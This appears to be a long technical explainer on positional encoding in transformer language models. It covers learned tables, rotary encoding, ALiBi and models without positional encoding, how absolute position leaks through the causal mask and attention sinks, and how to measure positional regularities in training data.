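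Nobody has established why the rows form a helix and not a straight line, which would preserve distances just as well. Another suggested reason in the comments is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before attention and would destroy information carried only by a vector's length. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The statistics of the training text may also influence the shape, since positions with similar contents receive similar gradients.

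Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five retrained at Stanford, and found the helix in eight. It was much less clear in the ninth, OpenAI's largest. In the OpenAI models, the first few rows of the table also lie further apart than neighbouring rows do later on. This spacing would make sense if the exact index were more useful near the start.

Row 0 lies so far from the others that Yedidia left it out of the plots. He connected this with the special end-of-text token that usually begins a GPT-2 prompt. Row 0 is also unusual because the causal mask lets the token there attend only to itself.

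Row 1,023 is also an outlier, and Yedidia could not explain why. The gradient rule may explain it. If every training block had exactly 1,024 tokens, the last token had no successor for the model to predict, and the mask prevented all earlier tokens from attending to it. Its row would then have received no gradient. Whether this happened depends on how OpenAI's training code split text into blocks.

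Wang and Chen tested how much position information trained tables contain. They fitted a linear formula to estimate a row's index from its components, using 512 rows of each table and checking the estimates on held-out rows. In a second test, they used a simple classifier to predict which of two rows came first.

| Table | Average error in the index | Errors in ordering two rows |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
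| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 5.08% |

Sinusoidal vectors give the index almost perfectly because the slowest sines are nearly straight lines over 512 positions. Wang and Chen attribute the gap between BERT and GPT-2 to the training task. An encoder fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, and nearby positions may be enough for that, while a decoder sees only earlier text. However, RoBERTa is also an encoder, and its error is less than a fifth of BERT's. The training procedure evidently matters a great deal, and BERT's two training stages probably explain part of its larger error.

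### How starting values affect what the table learns

Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, studied data whose true layout is not a line. Their main task resembles a small Sudoku, with a 4 × 4 grid that contains four kinds of symbol, some blanks and one marked cell. Each symbol may occur only once in any row or column, and the model must name the symbol in the marked cell. It receives the 16 cells as a single sequence, so cells 0 and 4 are neighbours in the grid but are four places apart in the input.

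They trained a four-layer encoder with one head per layer on 8,000 puzzles and tested it on puzzles chosen to be unlike any of these. Only the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the table's random starting values varied, and they repeated each setting with 15 random seeds. Every setting reached perfect accuracy on the training puzzles, but the test results differed widely:

| Starting $\sigma$ | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with weight decay |
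|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| 1.0 | 0.894 | 0.993 |
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.985 |
| 2.0 | 0.377 | 0.586 |

Without weight decay, sinusoids computed separately for the grid's rows and columns scored 0.977. The table that started at 0.2 came close to that score without any information about the grid and did better than rotary encoding (0.805) and ordinary one-dimensional sinusoids (0.781).

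They also compared each trained table with the two-dimensional sinusoids. Because the numbering of a learned vector's components is arbitrary, they first rotated each table to the best match. Tables with smaller starting values ended closer to the sinusoids. Across the settings of $\sigma$, closer tables had higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between distance and accuracy.

Ito and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing between "lazy" and "rich" learning in neural networks. A trained row is the sum of its random starting vector and the changes made in training. With 160 components, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all 16 cells start about equally far apart. When the starting vectors are long, the rest of the network can use them as arbitrary labels and memorise the training puzzles with little change to the table. When they are short, the learned changes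 make up most of the final row. Cells that play related roles in the puzzles receive related changes, so the grid emerges. Weight decay probably helps because it shrinks the random part throughout training.

Very small starting values worked poorly with Adam, the standard method for setting the size of each update. At $\sigma = 0.01$, accuracy was 0.588 with Adam and 0.885 with plain gradient descent. Smaller starting values are therefore not always better, and the best value depends on the optimiser.

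Two further experiments gave similar results. In a simulated network of 15 interacting nodes, tables with small starting values recovered the nodes' three groups. The other experiment used brain scans of 100 people, with each brain divided into 360 regions, and the model had to predict hidden activity from the visible regions. Small starting values gave the lowest errors on people outside the training set, and the trained rows grouped the regions in line with known functional networks.

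All three tasks have a fixed number of positions, and every example fills all of them, so every row of the table is trained. The results are good evidence for using a table on such data, but they give much less reason to prefer one for ordinary text. Ito and colleagues suggest that standard encodings may suit next-word prediction best.

### Choosing between a formula and a table

A table is most useful when every input has the same number of positions and their true arrangement is unknown or too irregular for a formula, as with brain regions or the fields of a fixed-format record. It can give one position a vector very different from its neighbours', which helps when a pattern depends on a single index. Small starting values and some weight decay are sensible defaults. Ito and colleagues got 99% accuracy using both.

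Learned and sinusoidal position vectors perform about equally well on text up to a known maximum length when data is plentiful. Sinusoids are safer with a small dataset because their formula gives every position a distinct vector in a regular pattern before training starts. The matrices that multiply those vectors must still be trained on examples of late positions, so sinusoids reduce the problem of rare positions but don't remove it.

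Anyone training a table should first count the real tokens at each index, after padding, packing and any index resets. If few texts reach the late rows, they can shorten the window, pack the texts or vary the index at which texts start. They should also record which types of document contribute to each row, because a row trained only on legal texts may encode features of those texts as well as position, even if it is well trained.

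Lengthening a trained table requires more training. Singh and colleagues found that patching a table without further training left accuracy at chance. *Zero-shot Entity Linking with Efficient Long Range Sequence Modeling* (2020) compared ways to fill the new rows before training when BERT's table is extended beyond 512 positions. On entity linking, copying the trained rows into the new half worked better than using random values or repeating the last row. If inputs will often exceed the training length, neither a table nor sinusoids is a good choice.

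## Encoding distance, or leaving position out

Most newer language models do not add a position vector to each token. Their designers build distance into the attention scores instead, or leave out positional encoding in some or all layers.

One reason to encode distance instead of absolute position is that a learned table has a length limit. Another is that many relations in text depend on how far apart two tokens are, regardless of where they appear. An English adjective usually comes just before its noun, whether at position 10 or position 10,000. A model that adds position vectors to its token embeddings can learn this, but training has to find query and key matrices that turn two absolute positions into a distance. A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on distance by design, so whatever a head learns about neighbouring tokens in one part of the window applies in every other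 part.

With a relative encoding, training data is scarce for long distances instead of late positions. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 997 pairs of tokens that are three places apart, but only 100 pairs that are 900 places apart.

Li traces relative encodings to a 2018 method that learned a vector for each distance up to a limit and added it to the keys. Google's T5 (2020) simplified this to one learned number per head for each range of distances. Such methods usually must handle every pair of tokens separately, which complicates fast implementations of attention. Rotary encoding avoids this because it changes each query and key individually, before the usual dot product.

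### Rotary encoding

Su and colleagues introduced rotary encoding, or RoPE, in 2021. It divides each query and key into pairs of components and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair with frequency $\theta$, let $q$ be the two query components at position $m$ and $k$ the two key components at position $n$. With the rotation matrix

$$R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix},$$

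the rotated vectors are $R(m\theta)q$ and $R(n\theta)k$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and two rotations in a row add their angles, so the new dot product is

$$\big(R(m\theta)q\big)^\top R(n\theta)k = q^\top R(-m\theta)R(n\theta)k = q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)k.$$

Only the difference between the two positions remains. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this follows from how rotations combine, so it holds for any choice of frequencies.

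The same score has a simple geometric form. If $\alpha$ is the angle of the query minus the angle of the key before rotation, the score is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha + (m-n)\theta\big).$$

Gradient descent sets $\alpha$ through the query and key matrices, so each head can learn its own preferred distance. For example, let $\theta = 1$, $q = (1, 0)$ and $k = (\cos 1, \sin 1) \approx (0.540, 0.841)$. Then $\alpha$ is −1 and the score is $\cos(m - n - 1)$, which peaks at the previous token. With the query at position 3 and the key at position 2, both vectors rotate to (−0.990, 0.141), and their dot product is 1. At positions 803 and 802, both rotate to (0.317, −0.948), and the dot product is again 1.

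A head with $d_h$ components has $d_h/2$ such pairs, and its score is the sum over all of them. The frequencies follow the sinusoidal formula, $\theta_r = b^{-2r/d_h}$ for $r = 0, 1, \dots, d_h/2 - 1$, with an adjustable base $b$ that was originally 10,000.

Rotary encoding acts inside each attention layer that uses it, whereas sinusoidal vectors are added only once, at the input. It usually leaves the values unrotated, so position affects how much attention a token gets but not directly what the token contributes. It adds no parameters and preserves the length of every query and key vector. When generating text, a model can rotate each key once, store it and reuse it for all later queries. Li warns that the position indices are easy to get wrong, because the code for prompts, replies, padding and packing must all assign the same index to the same token.

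Rotary scores, like the similarity of sinusoidal vectors, do not necessarily fall with distance. Li notes that they tend to decay only when many frequencies combine, so a particular head can score a distant token higher than a near one.

Long texts cause the same problem as with sinusoidal vectors, because the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. Li gives the example of Llama 2, whose heads have 128 components, or 64 pairs. 18 of these pairs never complete a full turn within the training length of 4,096 tokens. Position interpolation addresses this by dividing every index by the factor by which the window grows. This keeps the angles within the range covered in training but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. NTK-aware scaling raises the base instead. For a window eight times as long, the base goes from 10,000 to about 82,700, which leaves the fastest pair unchanged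 and slows the slowest pair by a factor of eight.

### ALiBi

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to distance. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j \le i$, the score in head $h$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - a_h\,(i - j).$$

The slope $a_h$ is a positive constant that the designers fix before training. Press and colleagues, who introduced ALiBi in 2021, gave a layer of eight heads the slopes 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, so the heads cover different ranges. A token 100 places back loses 50 points in the steepest head, which reduces its weight to almost nothing, but only 0.39 points in the gentlest.

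In the next example, a query can attend to itself and three earlier tokens, and the slope is 0.5. The third row gives the attention weights when all four dot products are equal. In the last row, the token three places back scores 2 points more than the others before the penalty.

| Distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Weight, equal dot products | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
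| Weight, distant token scores 2 more | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

A distant token can still receive more attention than a nearby one, but the farther away it is, the stronger its content match must be. ALiBi therefore favors recent text, which usually suits next-token prediction. This also explains why perplexity stayed low far beyond the training length in the test by Press and colleagues, because distant tokens have little influence in the steeper heads. Low perplexity on a long text is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the distant parts of it.

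RoPE can closely approximate ALiBi. Litzenberger's *Emulating ALiBi with RoPE* adds one slowly rotating pair to each head, with query components $(-N, 0)$ and key components $(0, 1)$. At distance $d$, the pair contributes $-N\sin(\theta d)$ to the attention score, which is nearly $-N\theta d$ when the angle is small. When tested on BLOOM-560M, a language model that uses ALiBi, this construction reproduced the original outputs almost exactly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, because it requires an extremely small $\theta$ and a very large $N$ (about 3.7 million for BLOOM's steepest head over 65,000 tokens).

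### Models without a positional encoding

A model with NoPE ("no positional encoding") adds no position vectors, rotations or distance penalties. In a decoder, token order then affects the output only through the causal mask.

Haviv and colleagues reported in 2022 that decoders trained without positional encodings still learn position. Other researchers have since confirmed that a simple classifier, or probe, can read a token's absolute position from the internal vectors. Averaging is one way for a network to get this information. If a head attends equally to all visible tokens, and the first token has a component that no other token has, then the output at position $i$ contains $1/(i+1)$ of that component. The share is 1 at position 0, 0.5 at position 1 and 0.1 at position 9, so a later layer can read the position from it. However, the difference between neighboring positions shrinks quickly,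 and the shares at positions 999 and 1,000 differ by only about one millionth.

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that NoPE models lost less accuracy than models with explicit encodings when inputs were longer than those in training. Their models had about 100 million parameters and short context windows, so these early results are weak evidence of how a large modern model would perform. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain NoPE models do not match the same architecture with an explicit encoding at the lengths used in training.

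### What open-weight models use in 2026

Rotary encoding is still the usual choice, but many recent models combine it with layers that have no positional encoding (NoPE). A common design alternates local and global layers. In a local layer, each token attends only to a sliding window of a fixed number of preceding tokens, which saves memory. In a global layer, it attends to all preceding tokens. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes a trend towards rotary encoding in the local layers and NoPE in the global ones.

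| Model | Positional encoding |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Rotary in every layer |
| SmolLM3 | Rotary in three layers out of four, none in the fourth |
| Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity | Rotary in local layers, none in global layers |
| Kimi K3 | None in any layer |

MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3 were released in 2026. SmolLM3, an early example of the mixture, came out in 2025. Some other models use partial rotary encoding, which rotates only a fraction of each query and key. GPT-2's learned table and BLOOM's ALiBi are older methods.

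Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no positional encoding. Raschka knows of no earlier model at the frontier of performance that dropped rotary encoding entirely. Besides the causal mask, K3 gets information about token order from Kimi Delta Attention, which the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists in 69 of the 93 layers. This form of linear attention reads tokens in order and updates a running memory, much as a recurrent network does.

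Dawes and colleagues studied how a global NoPE layer can get information about distance from the local layers around it. Suppose a local layer with a window of 64 tokens averages the vectors in the window. The outputs for neighbouring tokens are very similar because they share 63 of their 64 terms. The similarity falls to about 0.84 at a distance of 10 and is close to zero from a distance of 64 onwards. A global head can then attend more to nearby tokens by attending more to similar vectors. If a global NoPE layer does the averaging instead, the similarity gives much less information about distance. At position 1,000, the average covers nearly the same tokens as it did ten places earlier, and the similarity is 0.995.

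Dawes and colleagues tested this account on models with 120 million and 350 million parameters that alternated local and global layers. The preference for nearby vectors was present before training, grew during training and was stronger with smaller windows. Smaller windows also gave a lower loss, although they regard that result as preliminary. In an earlier study that they cite, probes could read absolute position from models with only global NoPE layers but not from models that also had local layers. This suggests that mixed models carry less information about absolute position, but a probe can miss information that the network uses.

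Developers mix layers with and without rotary encoding mainly to handle long inputs. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) found that methods based on rotary encoding perform less well at extended lengths and proposed a hybrid. Leaving rotations out of the global layers also spares developers from readjusting those layers' rotation frequencies each time they lengthen the context window.

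### How absolute position returns

Trained models with rotary encodings distinguish absolute positions, even though rotary scores depend only on distance and so give a model no direct way to tell position 5 from position 200. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this ability to the causal mask and to the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

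The mask has its effect through the softmax. Suppose that the score is some function $f$ of distance and nothing else. The attention weight between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}.$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator $Z_i$ has $i + 1$ terms, one for each token that the query can attend to, so it grows with the query's absolute position. How far into the sequence this growth matters depends on $f$. The next table gives a token's attention weight on itself, first when all scores are equal and then with an ALiBi slope of 0.5 and equal dot products.

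| Query position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| ALiBi, slope 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.393 |

With ALiBi, the attention weight settles within about ten tokens because distant tokens add almost nothing to the softmax denominator. With equal scores, the weight keeps changing, but each additional token changes it less.

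The other source is the first token. Under the causal mask, position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on the token there. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at position 0 of every input. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight different prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and found that the vector at position 0 was identical across prompts in every layer they measured, and about 14 times as long as a typical vector at later positions. Later tokens therefore have a fixed reference point, and their distance from it equals their absolute position. A head that attends to it can write information about position into a token's vector, and the queries and keys of later layers then contain that information.

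The first token is usually also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign attention somewhere even when no token is useful. Ruscio and colleagues measured the average share of attention that a token received from later tokens, in whichever head gave it the most. When they moved BOS to position 8, it received 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral, though position 0 still received 0.59 in Llama. Replacing BOS with an uncommon word reduced the share at position 0 to below 0.05 in Llama, so that model's sink depends strongly on the token. The evidence from Mistral is weaker because the share started at only 0.27 and was reported only as "below 0.40" after the replacement. Qwen-2.5-3B has no automatic BOS, and its sink was whatever token came first.

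These sinks apparently do not summarise the text, since a classifier trained to identify an article's topic from the vectors at the strongest sinks did no better than guessing. In Qwen, however, the output of two heads that read the sink depended largely on which token was at position 0. The first word of a prompt can therefore affect how such a model processes later text, independently of the word's meaning.

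### How much leaks, and where

To measure leakage, Ruscio and colleagues used 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. They sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens for each head and fitted two formulas to the attention between them. The first had a separate parameter for every distance, so it could capture any effect of distance alone. The second also included the two absolute positions. Leakage is the increase in $R^2$, the share of the variation that a formula explains, from the first formula to the second.

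They then removed the causal mask without retraining the model. Every query now summed over all 256 tokens, so the denominator no longer grew with position. They attributed the leakage that disappeared to the mask, and the leakage that remained to the vectors passing between layers.

| Query position | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
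| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

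Over the first five positions, the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. Leakage then drops steeply in all three models and is small after about 25 tokens. From position 5 to position 49, removing the mask makes almost no difference in Llama and Mistral, so nearly all of their leakage in that range comes from the vectors. In Qwen, the mask still accounts for about 80% of the leakage.

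To test the role of the first token, they replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token, with the mask already removed. Leakage over the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. The source of the remaining 60% is unknown. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the heads that attend most to the sink reduced average leakage by 8%, compared with 17% for the same number of random heads. Removing a few heads is therefore unlikely to eliminate a model's sensitivity to absolute position.

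Two inconsistencies in the paper call for caution. It defines its measure on scores before the softmax, which have no denominator. But removing the mask reduced leakage even in the first layer, where those scores depend only on the embeddings and could not have changed, so the measurements must include the softmax. The results also conflict on how much of Mistral's average leakage remains without the mask. One set gives 12% overall, while another gives about half or more in every layer, and an overall share cannot be lower than the share in every layer. The figures for the first five positions follow directly from the table above and do not have this problem.

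Ruscio and colleagues attribute Qwen's low leakage through the vectors to its NTK-scaled rotations, and the high share in Mistral's later layers to its sliding window. Each explanation rests on a single model, and the three models also differ in training data and in whether they use BOS. Confirming either explanation would require an experiment that changed only the encoding.

No input was longer than 768 tokens. In the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B, average leakage was steady up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length. The argument about the denominator makes a further decline plausible for heads that concentrate on nearby tokens, but it does not establish what happens at 10,000 or 100,000 tokens, where the rotations may also go beyond their training range.

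A small leak could still affect predictions, and Ruscio and colleagues did not measure its effect on the model's output. Their second formula adds only linear effects of absolute position, so it would largely miss a head that behaves differently at one index. Models can also get position from other sources, such as a count of characters or a document marker. A relative encoding therefore does not guarantee that a model ignores absolute position, especially at the start of the window, where many texts are most regular.

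### What rotary encoding lets a transformer compute

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, Conference on Language Modeling, October 2026) examines which patterns a transformer can recognise with and without rotary encoding. It analyses an idealised transformer that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The transformer's numbers have limited precision, and the same weights must work for strings of every length.

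Without an encoding, this transformer can test only conditions built by nesting and combining statements like "an *a* occurs somewhere earlier". It cannot refer to "the token just before this one" at every input length. Rotations that repeat after a whole number of tokens add only the ability to test a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. The model can then recognise strings of even length, for example, or strings that repeat *ab* from start to end. It still cannot determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because that requires counting symbols rather than positions.

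Ordinary rotary encoding does not have this ability at every length, because its fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and so never repeats exactly. The conference abstract by Jerad and colleagues attributes the ability to rotary encoding in general, but the paper's theorem covers only rotations that repeat.

Ordinary rotations do let a head attend to the token a fixed number of places back, up to a certain length. For example, a head with one pair and frequency 1 can have the score $C\cos(i - k - j)$, which peaks at the token $k$ places before the query. The tokens next to that one score $0.46C$ lower. As in the earlier example of a sinusoidal head, longer texts contain other tokens with almost the same score as the right one. A token 710 places from the right one scores only about $0.000000002C$ lower, and rounding can make the two scores equal. A larger $C$ or higher precision extends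 the range but does not remove the limit.

Jerad and colleagues trained small classifiers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. They recorded the longest length up to which each classifier made no errors.

Classifiers with specially constructed repeating rotations reached 500 on both the even-length task and the repeated-*ab* task, while the best NoPE runs reached 41 and 96. Ordinary rotary encoding never solved either task at every tested length, whatever its base. Sinusoidal vectors with repeating frequencies can also represent the solutions in theory, but training did not find those solutions, and classifiers with these vectors reached only 41 and 44.

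On the other tasks, ordinary rotary encoding sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the classifier had to check whether the last symbol was *a*, rotary encoding had a longer average error-free length than NoPE at six of the seven bases tested. When the first symbol mattered, NoPE averaged 470.5, while rotary encoding averaged between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base. When the classifier had to check whether *ab* occurred anywhere, a task that combined nearby and distant information, NoPE averaged 92.9 and rotary encoding between 46.1 and 61.9.

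The standard base of 10,000 gave the worst rotary result on both the first-symbol and last-symbol tasks, so it is not a safe default for every pattern. The experiments used small models and artificial strings, while large language models learn from far more varied text. Jerad and colleagues conjecture that partial rotary encoding, or a mixture of rotary and NoPE layers, would preserve access to distant tokens while keeping the benefit for nearby ones. They did not test this, because every rotary classifier in their experiments rotated all its components.

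## Measuring how much position predicts in the training data

Before training a model, a developer can measure how strongly tokens depend on position by counting how often each token occurs at each position, comparing the resulting distributions, and estimating how much the loss would fall if a predictor were given the position. The estimate is needed because a pattern that is obvious in the counts can still reduce the loss very little. It may affect few tokens, or the preceding words may already provide the same information.

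### Counting tokens by position

The counts should come from the finished training windows, since packing, truncation and special tokens all change which token appears at each index. They should exclude tokens that do not contribute to the loss. In the pretraining described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, the first token of a new document is never a prediction target, so a pattern confined to that token has no effect on the loss.

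The result is a table of counts with a row for each position and a column for each token. Dividing a row by its total gives the distribution $\mu_t$ for position $t$. Making one table by window index and another by position in the document is useful because packing can hide a pattern in the first table that is strong in the second.

Grouping later positions into ranges, such as 16–31 and 32–63, keeps the table small. The first positions keep separate rows because a single index may matter there. Each row also needs a count of the texts it includes, since positions 10 and 400 may differ only because short texts never reach position 400.

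### The saving from knowing the position

A predictor that sees neither the position nor the other tokens can do no better than use the overall frequencies $\bar\mu(v) = \sum_t w_t\,\mu_t(v)$, where $w_t$ is the share of all counted tokens that stand at position $t$. Its average loss is the entropy of those frequencies:

$$H(\bar\mu) = -\sum_v \bar\mu(v)\log_2 \bar\mu(v).$$

A predictor that knows the position can use $\mu_t$ instead, which gives an average loss of $\sum_t w_t H(\mu_t)$. To get the difference, replace the first $\bar\mu(v)$ in the entropy with its definition as a weighted sum and collect the terms for each position:

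$$H(\bar\mu) - \sum_t w_t H(\mu_t) = \sum_t w_t \sum_v \mu_t(v)\log_2\frac{\mu_t(v)}{\bar\mu(v)}.$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the token $X$ and its position $T$, written $I(X;T)$. It is zero if every row of the table is the same and positive otherwise. The inner sum is the saving at a single position. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and multiplying by 0.693 converts it to nats, the natural-logarithm units of the training loss.

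One example is a dataset of two-token texts in which "The" has probability 0.5 at position 0 and 0.1 at position 1, with all other words grouped as one alternative.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.881 |

Knowing the position lowers the average entropy from 0.881 bits to $(1.000 + 0.469)/2 = 0.735$ bits, a saving of 0.147 bits per token when computed from unrounded values. Position 1 contributes slightly more than position 0 (0.168 bits against 0.126) because the near-absence of "The" is also informative. Splitting "all other words" into separate tokens could raise the saving but not lower it, so a count that merges rare words gives a lower bound on the saving.

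An average over a long window can hide a strong local pattern. If "The" has probability 0.5 at position 0 and 0.1 at the other 999 positions, the saving is 0.73 bits at position 0 but averages only 0.0007 bits per token. A report of the average should therefore include a plot of the saving by position.

### Too few counts inflate the estimate

Random fluctuations make the rows of the table look more different than they are, so the formula overestimates the saving when data is scarce. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a proof that entropy computed from raw counts is on average too low, by about $(K-1)/2N$ nats for $K$ kinds of token and $N$ observations. Rows for single positions have fewer observations than the whole collection, so their entropy is too low by more. The standard Miller–Madow correction for mutual information subtracts

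$$\frac{(K-1)(n-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $n$ is the number of positions.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the correction is 0.036 bits with a million texts and 3.6 bits with 10,000. The 3.6-bit correction is useless because the formula assumes well-filled cells, and the table has 50 million cells for only 10 million tokens. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports this failure in measurements on neural networks. The correction averaged 0.114 bits with dense counts, but with sparse counts it changed an average estimate of 2.586 bits to −1.153 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

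A smaller table reduces overfitting. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applies the Miller–Madow correction to a related quantity, the mutual information between tokens at two positions, and repeats the estimate with tokenizers of several vocabulary sizes. A held-out test is safer, because it fits the position distributions on half of the texts, with some smoothing for unseen tokens, and measures the loss on the other half. Overfitted rows then raise the loss, so the estimated saving tends to be too low instead of too high.

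Another method is to shuffle the tokens and subtract the mutual information that remains. Montemurro and Zanette (2009) used it in *Towards the quantification of the semantic information encoded in written language* to measure how much information words carry about the section of a book they come from. *Complexity and universality in the long-range order of words* (2015) explains that rare words otherwise inflate the estimate. Across 5,258 English books, the information at the best section length for each book clustered around 0.2 bits per word. Knowing a word's position would not save this many bits per word in a large collection. In *The Origin of Species*, "instinct" is concentrated in two places, but other books need not have it there, so the pattern would mostly disappear when many books share one table.

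For a collection of texts, it is useful to shuffle tokens both across the whole collection and, separately, within each text. After the first shuffle, any apparent saving that remains is sampling error. After the second, it also includes the effect of document length, because only long texts have tokens at late positions. The difference between the two results estimates how much of the original saving comes from which texts reach each position, rather than from the order of tokens within them.

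### What the preceding tokens already reveal

A language model predicts from the preceding tokens, so the relevant saving is the one that remains once it has them. If $C$ is the context available to the predictor, this is the conditional mutual information

$$I(X;T \mid C) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid C, T).$$

Suppose that a start token precedes every text in the two-position dataset and that the predictor sees the previous token. That token is the start token at position 0 and a word at position 1, so it already identifies the position. The saving from adding the index therefore falls from 0.147 bits to zero, although the pattern is as strong as before.

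Conditioning on earlier tokens can also raise the saving from knowing the position. Suppose each text is a string of 0s and 1s. The first symbol is a fair coin toss, every symbol at an odd position differs from the one before it, and every later symbol at an even position repeats the one before it. Both symbols have probability 0.5 at every position, so a table of counts by position shows no pattern. But a predictor that sees only the previous symbol saves a full bit per token after the first if it also knows whether the position is odd or even. Counting separately for each preceding token, or each preceding pair, can catch such cases, though the table grows quickly.

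The saving is always zero when the context is the whole prefix, because the token at position $t$ has exactly $t$ tokens before it, so the length of the prefix is the position. A positional encoding therefore gives no new information to a causal model that can attend to every earlier token in the window. It only makes the position easier to read than it is from the causal mask alone. An encoder has no causal mask, so there the encoding does add information.

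*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this distinction. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Usable information is how much lower the loss is for the best predictor in a limited family that has the input than for the best one that lacks it. Computation can increase usable information, but never ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that features of an input can make existing information more usable without creating any. It also describes a conditional version, which measures what one input adds once the model has another.

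A developer can train two small models that differ only in their access to position and compare their held-out losses at each index. The result depends on the models' size and design. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) includes such a comparison for causal models with about 60 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens. The loss was 3.81 nats without an encoding, 3.79 with a learned table, 3.74 with fixed absolute position vectors, 3.73 with rotary encoding and 3.71 with ALiBi. These gains of 0.02 to 0.10 nats cannot come from new information about the index. Position-dependent patterns in the data cannot explain all of the gains either, since encodings also help a model find nearby words. A sharp drop in loss at particular indices would be better evidence of such patterns than a lower average loss.

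### How data preparation creates and removes regularities

Suppose that "The" opens half of all documents and has a probability of 0.1 everywhere else. If windows are long, its overall frequency is also about 0.1. The saving at index 0 then depends on how many windows begin at the start of a document:

| Windows that begin a document | Probability of "The" at index 0 | Saving at index 0, in bits |
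|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.737 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.222 |
| One in ten | 0.14 | 0.012 |
| Almost none | 0.10 | 0.000 |

The saving falls much faster than the share of aligned windows, so even partly random cuts remove most of the pattern. Plain packing of long documents comes close to the last row. In an example from *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), *Moby-Dick* fills 35 windows of 8,192 tokens, and only one can begin with the opening of the book.

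*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) examined the effect of such cuts on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. For strings of 1 to 64 tokens from the training data, Izzo compared each model's next-token probabilities with the actual next-token frequencies, counted separately for strings at the start of a training window, 1 token in, and 1,024 tokens in. The probabilities matched all three sets of frequencies almost equally well. Because the cuts fall at arbitrary points, strings at the start of a window have the same statistics as strings elsewhere, so treating them differently would not improve a model's predictions. Izzo found the result surprising, since a model always processes a window from its start. The match was closer still for frequencies counted across all positions, partly because they draw on about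 2,049 times as much data.

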